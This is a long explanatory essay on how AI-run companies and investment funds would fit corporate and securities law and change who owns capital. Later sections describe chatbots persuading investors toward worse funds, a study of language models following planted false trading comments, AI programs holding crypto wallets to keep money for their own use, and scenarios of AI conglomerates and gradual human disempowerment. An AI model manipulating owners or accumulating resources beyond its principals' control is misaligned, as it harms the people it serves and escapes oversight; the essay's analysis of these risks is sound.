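Delaware law puts a corporation's business under the direction of its board, but the board can delegate most of the work. In *Grimes v. Donald* (1996), the state's Supreme Court treated an informed decision to delegate as a normal business judgement, so long as the directors don't give up their own duties. A board could therefore let an AI set prices, hire staff or plan a budget.

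Directors still have to vote on some decisions, including mergers, which are a common way to sell a startup. In 2024 a Delaware judge let a lawsuit proceed against directors of the games company Activision Blizzard, partly because they had approved an incomplete draft of its merger agreement with Microsoft. Within months, Delaware's legislature changed the law to let a board approve an agreement in "substantially final form". An AI can find the buyer, negotiate the price and write the agreement, but the board has to approve it.

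Directors also have to monitor the company. Under cases that began with *Caremark* in 1996, they can be personally liable if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious problems to them. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let such a claim proceed against directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell, whose board had no process for monitoring food safety before a deadly listeria outbreak. The board of a company run by AI would need some way to learn what the AI was doing.

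Investment advisers, including the firms that manage venture funds, owe their clients a different set of duties. The SEC's 2019 interpretation of the Investment Advisers Act requires an adviser to give advice in the client's best interest, based on a reasonable understanding of what the client wants, and to disclose conflicts of interest. A contract can narrow these duties but can't waive them. In 2017 guidance, SEC staff applied the same standard to "robo-advisers", which use software to manage people's portfolios.

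None of this requires a person to pick each investment. An adviser registered with the SEC has to name an individual as its chief compliance officer, but firms that advise only venture funds don't have to register. A venture firm could let an AI choose its startups if it told its investors, had good reason to trust the system and kept checking that it worked.

The nurse from the earlier example gets little direct protection from these duties. Legally, the adviser's client is the fund, not the pension scheme that invests in it or the scheme's members. The pension scheme must rely mainly on the partnership agreement and the rule against misleading a fund's investors.

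### Who pays when an AI gets it wrong?

The firm that uses an AI is normally legally responsible for it, because nobody can sue software. Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility after its website chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about refunds. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal rejected what it took to be an argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger.

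The SEC took a similar approach to Two Sigma, a large hedge fund manager that trades with computer models. Two Sigma's staff knew by 2019 that some models had weaknesses that could hurt clients' returns, but according to the SEC the firm didn't fix the problem until 2023. In the meantime an employee made unauthorised changes to several models. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the clients who had lost out and agreed in January 2025 to pay $90 million in penalties. The SEC's case was that the firm had failed to fix a weakness it knew about, so the SEC did not need to show that the models were bad at investing.

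An AI can lose a client's money without anyone having to pay it back. Advisers don't promise good results, and an honest mistake after careful work usually isn't a breach of duty, whether a person or a model made it. Fund agreements often go further and excuse the manager from liability for anything short of gross negligence. The AI's supplier has usually limited its own liability by contract too.

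In 2018, a trading system called K1 lost more than $20 million in a single day for the company of Samathur Li Kin-kan, a Hong Kong investor. He accused Tyndaris, the firm that had sold him the service, of exaggerating what K1 could do. The dispute never produced a judgment on who was responsible for the trades. His argument makes sense because it is much easier to prove that a salesman made a false statement than that an algorithm made an unreasonable trade.

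### Can an AI own the investments itself?

Owning property requires legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and owe duties in one's own name. People and companies have it, but AI systems do not. Idaho and Utah have passed laws that expressly deny it to AI.

A company can own property while software makes its decisions, however, and the law professor Shawn Bayern has proposed a way to remove the people altogether:

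1. Someone sets up an LLC and gives it some assets.
2. Its founding agreement commits the company to doing whatever a particular program decides.
3. The founder, who is the only member, leaves.

If this worked, the program could use a company's legal rights without a human owner. But LLC statutes usually dissolve a company that has no members. In Delaware this happens unless a new member joins within a set period, normally 90 days. Bayern responds that some states' laws may let the founding agreement override the rule, or that two LLCs could each become the other's only member. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written a detailed reply, doubts that courts would read the statutes this way. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

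A company like this would also struggle with everyday business. American banks generally have to identify an individual who controls a company before they open its first account, and someone has to sign its tax returns.

An AI could use cryptocurrency to control assets in practice long before any law allowed it to own them. Cryptocurrency can be held without a bank, and a program that has the secret key to a digital wallet can spend what is in it, whoever legally owns the money. A judge can order a person to hand over a key and jail them if they refuse, but can't jail a program, so the court would have to find whoever runs the program or the computers it uses.

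### When approval is only a formality

A law can specify who must approve a decision, but it can't easily ensure that this person knows enough to disagree.

Courts have therefore looked at how people reached a decision. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court ruled that the directors of Trans Union, a railcar leasing company, were grossly negligent when they approved its sale because they had not informed themselves. They had approved it at a two-hour meeting, after a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, without reading the merger agreement. The court ruled against them even though the sale price was well above the shares' market price.

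The ruling frightened directors, and Delaware soon let companies protect them from paying damages for carelessness, which most large companies did. The protection doesn't cover bad faith, so directors who deliberately ignored their duties could still be liable, but those who merely trusted an AI too much would probably not have to pay.

Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees or carefully chosen experts. The statute refers to experts as persons, so it's unclear whether advice directly from an AI would count. A cautious board could strengthen its directors' legal position by having an officer review and present the AI's report, even if the officer added nothing to it.

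The SEC dealt with a version of this problem in shareholder voting. Some advisory firms fill in an asset manager's votes in advance and submit them automatically unless the manager steps in. In 2020 the SEC let the practice continue but told managers who use it to consider whether they would catch new information that a company published between the recommendation and the vote.

European data protection law goes further by restricting decisions about individuals that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. European regulators advise that a company can't escape the rule by adding a token human, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied the rule to SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. The court held that producing the score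 can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even though the lender formally decides.

That is close to the economists' idea of real authority, because the court considered what had determined the outcome rather than just who had the right to decide. But the rule protects individuals, such as loan applicants, and would rarely cover a fund's choice between companies. The Delaware approach is more relevant to a company's own board, and it mostly tests whether directors made an effort. Directors who approved every AI proposal could probably satisfy it by reading the papers, asking questions and keeping good minutes, even if none of them could have spotted a mistake.

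## How would AI change where capital goes and who earns the returns?

If owners and boards approved whatever their AI systems proposed, investing skill would matter less and initial wealth would matter more. Trammell and Patel reach this conclusion in *Capital in the 22nd Century* by arguing that capital will receive a growing share of all income, and that the wealth of its largest and most patient owners will grow faster than everyone else's.

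### Why capital's share of income might rise

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next because rich people save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as owners accumulate hammers, each hammer earns less. Workers become scarcer relative to hammers, so their wages rise. Robots would break this pattern because they could use the extra hammers without more workers.

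Economists measure the difference with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. If labour becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to capital, firms use about σ percent more capital per worker. In the standard model with fixed technology,

capital income ÷ labour income = c × (K/L)^(1 − 1/σ)

where K is the amount of capital, L is the amount of labour and c is a constant. When σ is below 1, the exponent is negative, so accumulating capital shrinks its owners' share of income. When σ is above 1, their share grows. Starting from a capital share of one third:

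| Capital per worker | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's level | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 10 times as much | 5% | 33% | 61% |
| 100 times as much | 0.5% | 33% | 83% |

(Capital's share never collapsed like this in practice, partly because better technology let each worker make use of more capital.)

Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not been a close substitute for labour in the American economy. They are therefore predicting a change in how the economy works, and we can't learn much from past data about when it will come.

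### Would labour's share fall to nothing?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) finds it plausible that AI will raise capital's share of income, but doubts that the share will approach 100 percent. That would require machines that perfectly replace people at everything, or capital that grows without limit. Capital keeps growing only while the next machine earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward its owner for waiting. Albrecht puts that reward at 3 to 5 percent a year and thinks AI hardware could lose 30 percent of its value a year as newer models replace it. A new machine would then have to earn at least 33 percent a year, however many machines already existed. If returns fell below that, accumulation would stop, perhaps with capital's share at 70 or 80 percent.

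Obsolescence may not be much of an obstacle, though. Old hardware loses value because equally good hardware gets cheaper, which also makes hardware easier to accumulate. An owner who needs 33 percent a year on a $1,000 chip has to charge $330 in rent. If an equally good chip costs $700 a year later, the rent falls to $231. While prices keep falling, firms have a reason to use ever more computing power per worker, and if σ is above 1, capital's share keeps rising. Albrecht's argument is stronger for assets that don't get cheaper, such as land.

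Demand might also hold down capital's share. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, Trammell said the effect of automation on capital's share is ambiguous. People might get all the machine-made goods they want and spend the rest of their money on things they want a person to do, such as dancing in a ballet. Trammell still expects capital's share to rise, because new products keep appearing. Centuries ago, a Mongolian who could imagine only more horses, yogurt and yurts might have predicted that people would eventually spend nearly everything on singers, without foreseeing the new products they would want to buy.

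Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, took human services more seriously in the same interview. Patients might pay extra for a doctor to deliver a diagnosis in person even if AI did the rest of the job. But Imas said nobody has collected data on how much extra people would pay, or for which jobs.

If capital's share of income rose to 60 percent, income from capital would exceed all wages, and differences between investors would matter much more than they do now. The argument about investors therefore doesn't depend on the share reaching 100 percent.

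Capital would probably also move to different places. Over the past 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones, largely by importing equipment and methods that made their workers more productive. If machines no longer needed workers, companies could build factories wherever energy and land were cheap. Trammell and Patel note that American firms are already building data centres in the Gulf states because of the oil, not the labour. But natural resources account for only about 5 percent of world income, so even poor countries with plenty of them might not catch up with rich ones.

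### Why large investors might still earn more

Trammell and Patel predict that personal investing skill will stop mattering, though a trading firm with private knowledge might at first get more out of an AI than an outsider with the same budget. They expect that knowledge to lose its value as the world changes.

For now, users who can spot an AI model's mistakes have an advantage over those who can't. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) found in a live test that AI models could beat the market, but not reliably when they acted alone. They made mistakes in finding data, interpreting accounts and doing arithmetic, and those mistakes led to bad investments unless someone corrected them.

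Large portfolios could keep their advantage for longer. Piketty found that between 1980 and 2010 the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns, which he attributed to better managers and a wider choice of investments. Good advice has a fixed cost, and a large portfolio can spread that cost over more money.

Suppose the best AI advice costs $1 million a year and assets earn 20 percent before that cost. A $10 million portfolio would keep half of its $2 million return, while a $1 billion portfolio would keep $199 million of its $200 million return.

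| | $10 million portfolio | $1 billion portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| Return after paying for advice | 10% | 19.9% |
| Growth over ten years if the cost of advice rises with the portfolio | 2.6 times | 6.1 times |
| Growth over ten years if advice stays at $1 million | 3.6 times | 6.2 times |

The owner of a $5 million portfolio would spend the whole return on advice. A cheaper adviser would leave the owner better off, even if the portfolio returned only 15 percent.

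But small investors can share an adviser. If a hundred people with $10 million each put their money in one fund, each pays $10,000 a year for advice and earns 19.9 percent. Ordinary investment funds already work this way, and software is easier to share than a human expert's time. The cost of advice would therefore create a lasting gap in returns only if something such as regulation, high fees or distrust of the fund kept small investors from pooling their money.

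Companies often grow fastest while they are still private, when only founders, early employees and large investors can own them. Trammell and Patel report that private firms held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent now. They think the share rose mostly because more of a company's value now lies in ideas and technology. Outsiders find these hard to assess, and a company that described them publicly would help its competitors. Large investors can pay to investigate privately, so they offer more for the shares than the public would.

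Trammell and Patel wrote in December 2025, when the leading AI startups were still private. SpaceX and Anthropic have since gone public. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that SpaceX raised $75 billion in June. A company that needs this much money has a strong reason to sell shares to the public. Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20 percent of its offering for individual investors.

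Most savers will own shares in AI companies through index funds, which buy every company in a published list. *You can ignore AI giants like SpaceX, but your 401(k) won't* (Choe, 2026) reports that Nasdaq changed its rules to let some very large companies join its main index after only 15 trading days. Trammell told Patel that he expects it to keep getting easier for ordinary people to own a share of the whole economy.

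These savers still invested late. At the offer price of $83, Anthropic was already worth about $1.1 trillion, and the gains up to then had gone to its founders, employees and private investors. The shares then opened at $111.50 (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic makes stock market debut*), so anyone who had to wait for public trading paid about a third more than buyers in the offering.

Listing a company also does little for people who own no shares. Trammell and Patel cite 2023 figures showing that the richest 1 percent of American households own 54 percent of publicly traded stock, while the poorer half own 1 percent. Housing makes up about half of the poorer group's wealth, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to AI or robotics.

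### When the entrepreneur is also capital

New companies make new people rich, which limits how long old fortunes can dominate. When the startup in the earlier example was sold, its founders, employees and other shareholders received $400 million, and some of them may have started with almost nothing.

If an AI system founded and ran the company, no founder would get rich. The system's owner could keep the $400 million, minus the cost of running the system, and leave the money to their children. Trammell and Patel conclude that this source of turnover among the rich would disappear.

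Existing owners might not keep all of that money. If anyone could run an equally good AI founder for the price of the computing power, many investors would start similar companies and compete on price, and much of the $400 million would go to customers. Before full automation, AI could also produce more human founders, because someone who no longer has to hire twenty engineers needs less money to start a company and can keep more of the shares. This turnover among owners would continue until people had nothing to contribute besides money.

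### Saving, risk and the Kelly rule

Without wages or new human founders, people's relative wealth would depend on what they started with, how much they saved and how much risk they took.

Small differences in saving become large differences in wealth over time. Suppose two families start with the same wealth and earn 10 percent a year, but one reinvests all of its income and the other spends half. After 50 years, the first family's wealth has grown to 117 times its starting value and the second's to 11 times. In the interview, Trammell said that people who never tire of accumulating would eventually own most of the wealth. Imas replied that rich industrialists have historically given away much of their money, for instance by building libraries. Trammell and Patel think such spending, along with careless heirs, kept past fortunes from taking over the economy.

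The *Kelly rule* is a formula for how much to risk if you want your wealth to grow as fast as possible in the long run. More precisely, it maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Suppose an investor can repeatedly bet any fraction f of their wealth, with a 60 percent chance of winning an amount equal to the stake and a 40 percent chance of losing the stake. The expected growth in the logarithm of wealth from each bet is

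0.6 × ln(1 + f) + 0.4 × ln(1 − f)

This is highest when f is 0.2, so the Kelly rule is to bet 20 percent of current wealth each time. After 100 bets:

| Share of wealth staked | Wealth after 60 wins and 40 losses | Average over all possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4 times the start | 2.7 times |
| 20% (Kelly) | 7.5 times | 50 times |
| 50% | 0.03 times | about 13,800 times |
| 100% | Nothing | about 83 million times |

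Someone who always bets everything has the highest average, but only because of an almost impossible run of 100 wins, and in practice they go broke. Someone who bets 5 percent is safe but falls far behind.

Trammell and Patel use a mathematical result about many investors with the same opportunities and saving rates. If some of them invest roughly by the Kelly rule, the probability that those investors end up with nearly all the wealth approaches 100 percent over time. If the rich also have better opportunities, the winners come from those who were rich at the start. Trammell and Patel therefore advise anyone else who wants a large share of future wealth to take unusually high risks, but warn that this will probably bankrupt them.

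The rule depends on knowing the odds. An investor who thought the chance of winning was 70 percent would stake 40 percent of their wealth each time, and after 60 wins and 40 losses would have 22 percent less than they started with. An AI that judged probabilities more accurately could therefore help even if it chose the same investments. The result also takes a very long time to matter in venture capital. A fund lasts ten years and an investor may see only four or five in a row, so luck could easily outweigh the choice of strategy within one lifetime.

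Owners can keep deciding how much risk to take even if they know nothing about startups. But the South Korean employees in the pension experiment tended to move towards the AI's level of risk. If most people accept whatever their adviser suggests, the companies that set the advisers' defaults could strongly influence who ends up rich.

### What happens to the venture manager's fee?

The general partner of the $100 million fund earned $34 million over the fund's life, partly for choosing companies. If AI made it cheap to choose companies and no other part of the job was scarce, competition would push the general partner's pay down. Suppose the annual fee fell from 2 percent to 0.5 percent and the share of profit from 20 percent to 5 percent. If the fund invested the $15 million saved on fees and only got that money back, the general partner would earn $9.25 million, and the limited partners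 would end with $180.75 million instead of $156 million.

Something similar has happened in the stock market. Choe reports that only 21 percent of actively managed American stock funds survived the past decade and beat the average comparable index fund. Since 2024, investors have held more money in American index funds than in active ones, partly because index funds charge less.

Venture capital can't follow exactly the same path, because a startup decides who may buy its shares. If all funds had equally good software, they would want the same startup. They might bid the price of a 20 percent stake up from $10 million to $20 million, and selling that stake for $100 million would then return five times the investment instead of ten. The limited partners would save on fees but pay more for the stake.

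The money that selection used to earn would go to whatever was still scarce:

- **Founders.** While good human founders are rare, they can use competing offers to sell fewer shares for the same money.
- **Access.** A firm that founders especially want could keep charging 20 percent of profits even if its selection software cost almost nothing. Investors would be paying for its reputation and relationships.
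- **Private data.** A firm with decades of pitches, including those it rejected, can test and train its software on cases that competitors have never seen. The data would lose value as new companies came to look less like old ones.
- **Computing power.** A startup run by AI would spend more on computing and less on salaries. A cloud company could ask for shares in return for capacity, and would have more to offer than a fund with only money.

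The company that sells the selection software might not earn much from it. Trammell and Patel note that most of the profits from a new technology have historically gone to owners of the things used with it. Railways, for example, enriched many people who traded the goods that trains carried. A software supplier would earn more if its model were clearly better than the others and stayed that way.

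Famous venture firms would probably keep their fees the longest, because AI doesn't make their access to deals any less scarce. Lesser-known firms that mainly sell good judgement would have to cut their fees first. If AI systems eventually replaced human founders as well, access would lose much of its value too, because an AI founder would have no reason to prefer a famous investor unless the investor's name helped the company.

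### Would cheaper research put money in better places?

Better analysis should direct more money to good companies and less to bad ones, but Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz described a limit to this in a 1980 article. If market prices already reflected everything anyone could know, nobody would earn anything by paying for research. Investors would stop doing research, and prices would no longer reflect the information. *Grossman-Stiglitz Paradox* (2026) explains that prices therefore can never be perfectly accurate while information costs money.

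If AI makes research on companies cheaper, much less mispricing will remain in their shares. When research on a company costs $1 million, investors keep paying for it until one more investor would expect to make only about $1 million from mispriced shares. If AI does the same research for $10,000, they continue until that expected gain falls to about $10,000.

Startups may benefit less than large companies from AI-assisted investing, because less information about them is written down for a model to analyze. According to *Does Artificial Intelligence Make Financial Markets More Informative?*, stock prices have become more informative mainly for large firms, and AI has so far done less to improve forecasts about small ones. AI could therefore help investors allocate capital among established companies without helping them choose which new firms to fund, even though much innovation happens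 in new firms.

CFA Institute's *The Algorithmic Market Hypothesis* warns that cheap analysis can also create false signals, and that prices may increasingly reflect whatever interpretation the dominant algorithms share. If that interpretation is wrong, buying more of the same analysis won't correct the error.

### Would AI investors all make the same choices?

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios. They compared the models' responses after removing the part explained by the gap between an asset's price and its true value. What remained was more similar among more capable models. Models from the same company were not significantly more alike than models from different companies, so using several suppliers may give investors less variety than they expect.

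Correlation limits how much investors gain from asking many models. If the unexplained part of each model's trading has variance v, and any two models have an average correlation of r, the average of N models has a variance of

(1 − r)v/N + rv

Adding models shrinks the first term but leaves rv unchanged. In the experiment, even an unlimited number of models would have removed only about half of the variance. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a more extreme result: ten AI forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Their average correlation would be about 0.68 by the same formula.

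Agreement among language models can help keep prices accurate when the models are right. Ross and colleagues also simulated a market in which language models traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The price stayed closer to the asset's true value when more language models took part. The researchers then showed every model the same eight comments, all claiming that the estimate of true value was 25 to 30 percent too high. When only language models were trading, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times that of the random traders.

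The false comments also told the models to trade on the lower estimate, so the test partly measured how readily models follow bad instructions. The market had only one asset, and the experiment included no human investors, who also fall for false stories. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes Federal Reserve experiments in which AI agents herded less than people and relied more on their own information. Another study it covers found that models copied analysts' ratings when shown them. None of the studies it reviews measured herding among AI agents in live trading.

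Widespread use can also remove the advantage of having the best model. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, tested this with a game in which 11 AI agents repeatedly chose one of two sides, and those on the less crowded side won. Their mathematical model predicts that the stronger agents lose their advantage when they make up this share of the players:

f* = 2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1)

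In this setup, for example, if weaker agents choose the more popular side 60 percent of the time and stronger agents avoid it 80 percent of the time, the stronger agents lose their advantage once they make up a quarter of the players.

In the experiment, one agent using Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better than ten using a weaker Gemini model, though the difference was noisy. Two or three Pro agents had no advantage, and six did worse than the weaker agents because the six tended to choose the same side. Giving each agent a private random number to help it vary its choices did not restore the advantage.

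The game's rules penalize players for making the same choice, which only partly matches how venture capital works. When several funds want the same startup, its price rises, but the extra money and attention may also help it succeed.

The bigger danger for startups is that every fund rejects the same unusual idea. Suppose a good but strange company has a 5 percent chance of convincing any one investor. If it pitches to 30 investors who judge independently, it has a 79 percent chance of getting at least one offer. If all 30 rely on the same model and the same information, its chance could be as low as 5 percent. Independent investors also waste more money, because a bad company needs to fool only one of them. But missing a great company usually costs a venture fund more than backing a bad one, so venture funds could lose a lot if investors all judge alike.

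Investors could keep some variety by giving their systems different private data, different goals or different levels of risk. They would have a financial reason to, because an investor who finds value that others overlook can buy at a low price. It is much less certain that similar models would find different opportunities.

### Would one conglomerate absorb the rest?

An essay on the forum LessWrong, *If all invested dollars are managed by agents*, takes the idea of similar AI investors to an extreme:

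1. Everyone gets access to equally powerful AI and tells it to earn the highest possible return.
2. The AI agents reach similar conclusions about which opportunities are good, but some get lucky and pull ahead.
3. The leaders enter markets that are hard for newcomers to join, such as making advanced chips, and set prices just low enough to discourage competition.
4. They reinvest their profits in the next best market or merge with the companies already there.
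5. Large human companies become slow and distracted, but an AI company can copy itself to manage each new business, so nothing stops it from growing.
6. Eventually one company owns almost everything.

To take over, a company needs a higher return than the others year after year, so a lucky start isn't enough. If one company has $100 billion, another has $10 billion and both earn 20 percent a year, the larger one stays ten times as big. A company that began with 10 percent of all capital and earned 20 percent a year would need about 525 years to reach 90 percent if everyone else earned 19 percent, or about 103 years if they earned 15 percent. The essay assumes that all the agents are equally capable, so a lasting difference in returns would have to come from something else, such as large fixed costs or control of a scarce resource.

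AI companies can probably also grow too large to be efficient. Copying a manager solves the shortage of managers, but the copies still have to share information and agree on where the money should go. They may also share blind spots. A mistaken belief about energy prices could damage every division of the conglomerate at once, while independent companies might have made different bets. With no competitors left, the conglomerate would also lack outside prices and rival products against which to check its decisions.

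Governments could block the mergers, though this might be harder if the conglomerate became rich enough to influence them. Even if one company absorbed the others, it could have many owners. Shareholders of the companies it bought could receive shares in the conglomerate, just as someone with a broad index fund already owns a small part of hundreds of competitors. The essay predicts many shareholders, with those whose agents were lucky early on owning vastly more than the rest.

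### An economy where owners make no production decisions

Competition can continue under centralised ownership. In a footnote, Trammell and Patel describe an economy in which the state owns all the capital but doesn't plan what to produce. AI entrepreneurs compete with each other, try new products and sell to other AI-run companies. Each needs to follow only the prices and facts that affect its own business. People receive regular payments, decide what to buy and still make political decisions, but they make no decisions about production.

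They present this as a limiting case. If large pools of capital earn more than small ones, combining it all would be efficient, and private ownership would be worth keeping mainly because it spreads power. Private ownership could look much the same from day to day, with AI entrepreneurs competing for money from AI-run funds and people collecting dividends instead of payments from the state.

The nurse in the earlier example already lives much like this, but it would be new for the general partner and the founders. Today they direct capital and grow rich from doing it well. In this economy, they would receive income on the same terms as the nurse, based on what they owned or what the state chose to pay them.

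## Could owners lose their wealth as well as their say?

Owners who make no decisions can still live well on their dividends, as long as they own a meaningful share of the economy and somebody enforces their claims. But most new wealth might go to others even if the courts protect every shareholder, or governments and AI systems might stop respecting human property altogether.

### How owners could lose ground while the law protects them

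*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), an essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, assumes that people own all the capital when advanced AI arrives and that no war or revolution follows. Millidge argues that even under these favorable conditions, their share of the economy would shrink. One reason is that investors know less than the managers they rely on, but his other reasons would apply even to well-informed owners.

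A new kind of economy needs new kinds of capital, and owners of the old kinds can fall behind. Before the Industrial Revolution, most capital was farmland, which earned a fairly predictable return. Factories and railways could earn much more and kept expanding, so industrialists who started with little overtook families with large estates. Today's owners mostly hold houses, land and shares in existing companies. After full automation, the most valuable assets might be computing power, AI systems or something nobody has invented yet, and owners would have to recognise these assets and move their wealth into them in time.

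Nobody can buy a small piece of everything, which would solve this problem. An index fund holds today's big companies, while most of the growth in an economic upheaval comes from new ones. Even a professional investor can't buy into every startup in Silicon Valley. Some of the fastest-growing firms also need very little outside money. A successful website, for example, can be so cheap to build that its founders keep most of the shares.

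Some of the gains could also go to the AI systems themselves. Suppose people own all the data centres and rent them to independent AI systems for $100 an hour. One system earns $100 from an hour of computing and has nothing left after rent. Another earns $130 and keeps $30. To collect that $30, the owners would need to know what the hour was worth to each system and charge it accordingly. Feudal landlords came close to doing this, because a field's yield was predictable and tenants had few alternatives. They couldn't do it to an industrialist, who knew far better than they did what a factory on their land would earn. In a fast-changing economy, owners would get many of these prices wrong, and the AI systems could invest whatever they kept.

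Only this last problem necessarily moves wealth from people to AI. If the nurse's pension fund misses the next great company, whoever gets rich instead may well be human. For wealth to move to AI, systems must also be able to keep money for their own use. The law doesn't let them own money, but a program that holds the key to a cryptocurrency wallet can control the money in it.

### The arithmetic of a leak

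Millidge's final point is that small losses compound. If owners lose a fraction L of their share in each round of growth, then after n rounds they have

(1 − L)^n

of what they started with. A loss of 1 percent per round halves their share after about 69 rounds. But if the economy grows by a fraction g in each round, their wealth is multiplied by (1 − L)(1 + g) every time. With a 1 percent loss and an economy that doubles, that is 0.99 × 2, or 1.98. Owners would get almost twice as rich in every round while their share fell.

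An economy that doubled 69 times would be about 590 quintillion times its original size, so growth would probably run into physical limits long before a 1 percent leak halved owners' share. Larger leaks are a more realistic threat. Millidge thinks existing owners now capture less than half of the value that growth creates. The table assumes that people own everything at the start and covers ten doublings, which make the economy 1,024 times larger.

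| Share lost per doubling | Doublings until the share halves | Owners' share after ten doublings | Owners' wealth after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 90% | 926 times the start |
| 10% | 6.6 | 35% | 357 times |
| 30% | 1.9 | 2.8% | 29 times |
| 50% | 1 | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| 60% | 0.8 | 0.01% | About a tenth |

This version of the formula is harsh because it applies the loss to all of owners' wealth, including what they accumulated long ago. If AI systems took half of owners' new gains but none of their existing wealth, owners would still have 5.6 percent of the economy after ten doublings, instead of 0.1 percent, and would be 58 times as rich as at the start. If AI systems took only 1 percent of new gains, owners' share would take about 138 doublings to halve.

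When the economy grows slowly, a gradual loss of share is more likely to leave owners poorer in absolute terms. At 3 percent annual growth, this happens if they lose more than about 2.9 percent of their share each year.

Even owners whose wealth grows may struggle to buy things in fixed supply. In the row with a 30 percent loss, owners are 29 times richer, but if land prices rose as fast as the economy, they could afford less than 3 percent of the land they could afford at the start. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) distinguish between relative disempowerment, in which people stay wealthy but lose influence over the economy, and absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. They think competition with AI for land, energy and raw materials is one way a comfortable population could become poor.

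Even if no wealth leaked from its owners, AI systems could come to hold a larger share of it by spending less than people do. Trammell and Patel expect the most patient savers to end up with most of the wealth, and an AI system might never want luxuries. In *Dos Capital*, a reply to their essay, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that AI systems told to maximise returns would eventually control all the capital if they could own it. That could take a long time. If AI systems started with 0.1 percent of all wealth and spent nothing, while everyone earned 20 percent a year and people spent 2 percentage points of that, the AI systems would own half of all wealth after about 411 years.

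People might also hand over their wealth willingly. *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, a February 2026 essay by Jan Kulveit, compares people living alongside much more capable AI to a five-year-old, whose parents can usually change what the child wants. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.) The chatbots that persuaded investors to pick the worse of two funds had a far smaller advantage over them than parents have over a five-year-old. An owner expertly persuaded to sign a bad contract would lose the money legally.

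### How much did the aristocrats keep?

Millidge's main historical comparison is with the landed aristocracy. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and dominated politics when the Industrial Revolution began, but within 100 to 200 years they were minor players at best. If capital had been enough to secure their position, they should have been able to buy the new economy.

British records suggest that aristocrats adapted better than this account implies. *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018* (Bond and Morton, 2024) covers the 4,014 hereditary peers who died in that period, with probate values, the official figures for what people leave at death, for 3,074 of them. Farmland lost almost two thirds of its value between the late nineteenth century and the early twentieth, but the peers' wealth didn't fall with it. Their wealth began to decline among those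 who inherited their titles in the early 1920s.

British peers' average fortune fell from more than £20 million in the first decades of the twentieth century to about £5 million, in today's money, according to The Conversation's *The British aristocracy*. But the median peer remained a millionaire throughout. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022), an earlier article by the same researchers, dates the serious losses to the Second World War and after, and finds that new peerages for rich businessmen had hidden an earlier decline. From the 1980s the peers' fortunes recovered to Victorian levels after inflation, though not relative to the rest of the economy. Millidge predicts roughly the same for people after full automation, who may be as rich as ever but far poorer relative to the economy.

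The landed gentry, who ranked below the peers, also kept their wealth through the farming slump, without owning a share in every new firm. In *The Wealth of the English Landed Gentry, 1870–1935*, the historian Mark Rothery shows that families in Devon, Hertfordshire and Lincolnshire did so by moving money out of land and into safer investments.

Politics explains the peers' losses better than new industries do. Parliament raised the top rate of inheritance tax from 20 to 40 percent in 1920, and the rate later reached 80 percent. The richest 1 percent of Britons owned about 70 percent of the country's wealth at the end of the nineteenth century and less than 20 percent in the early 1980s. The peers' fortunes fell roughly in line with those of other rich people, including the industrialists who had supposedly displaced them.

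The peers had also just lost much of their political power. In 1909 the House of Lords rejected a budget that included new taxes on land, and in 1911 Parliament took away its power to block tax bills. Heavy taxation followed within a decade. The loss of power can't be the main reason the peers lost wealth, because rich people who had never sat in the Lords lost about as much. Two world wars and the politics that followed them probably mattered more, so the case gives only limited support to the idea that wealth doesn't last long without control.

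The evidence has large gaps. It starts in 1858, long after the first factories opened, so it can't show how far industrialists had already gained on landowners. It also leaves out land held in family settlements, which included many of the most important estates, so the lack of a connection between farmland prices and peers' wealth is less surprising. British aristocrats also fared better than those in some other countries. Revolutionaries in France and Russia seized nobles' land, and Bond and Morton contrast the British peers' fortunes with the more modest ones of Swedish nobles, as found by Bengtsson, Missiaia and colleagues (2019) in *Aristocratic Wealth and Inequality in a Changing Society*.

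A more basic difference between the two cases is that the industrialists owned what they built, while an AI that founds a company may well be somebody's property. The company would then belong to the AI's owner, just as a factory would have belonged to a landowner who owned the industrialist.

### Could loyal AI protect owners' share?

If owners had AI systems with exactly the owners' goals and as much capability as any other AI, people who held 99 percent of the capital would also direct about 99 percent of the inventors, founders and fund managers. Their systems would be among the first to enter any new industry. They would also know as much about prices as the systems they traded with, so they would rarely give away $30 without noticing.

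Christiano made an early version of this argument in *Machine intelligence and capital*. An investor can't own a talented engineer, who may quit, demand a raise or start a rival firm, but whoever produces machines will probably be able to own and control them.

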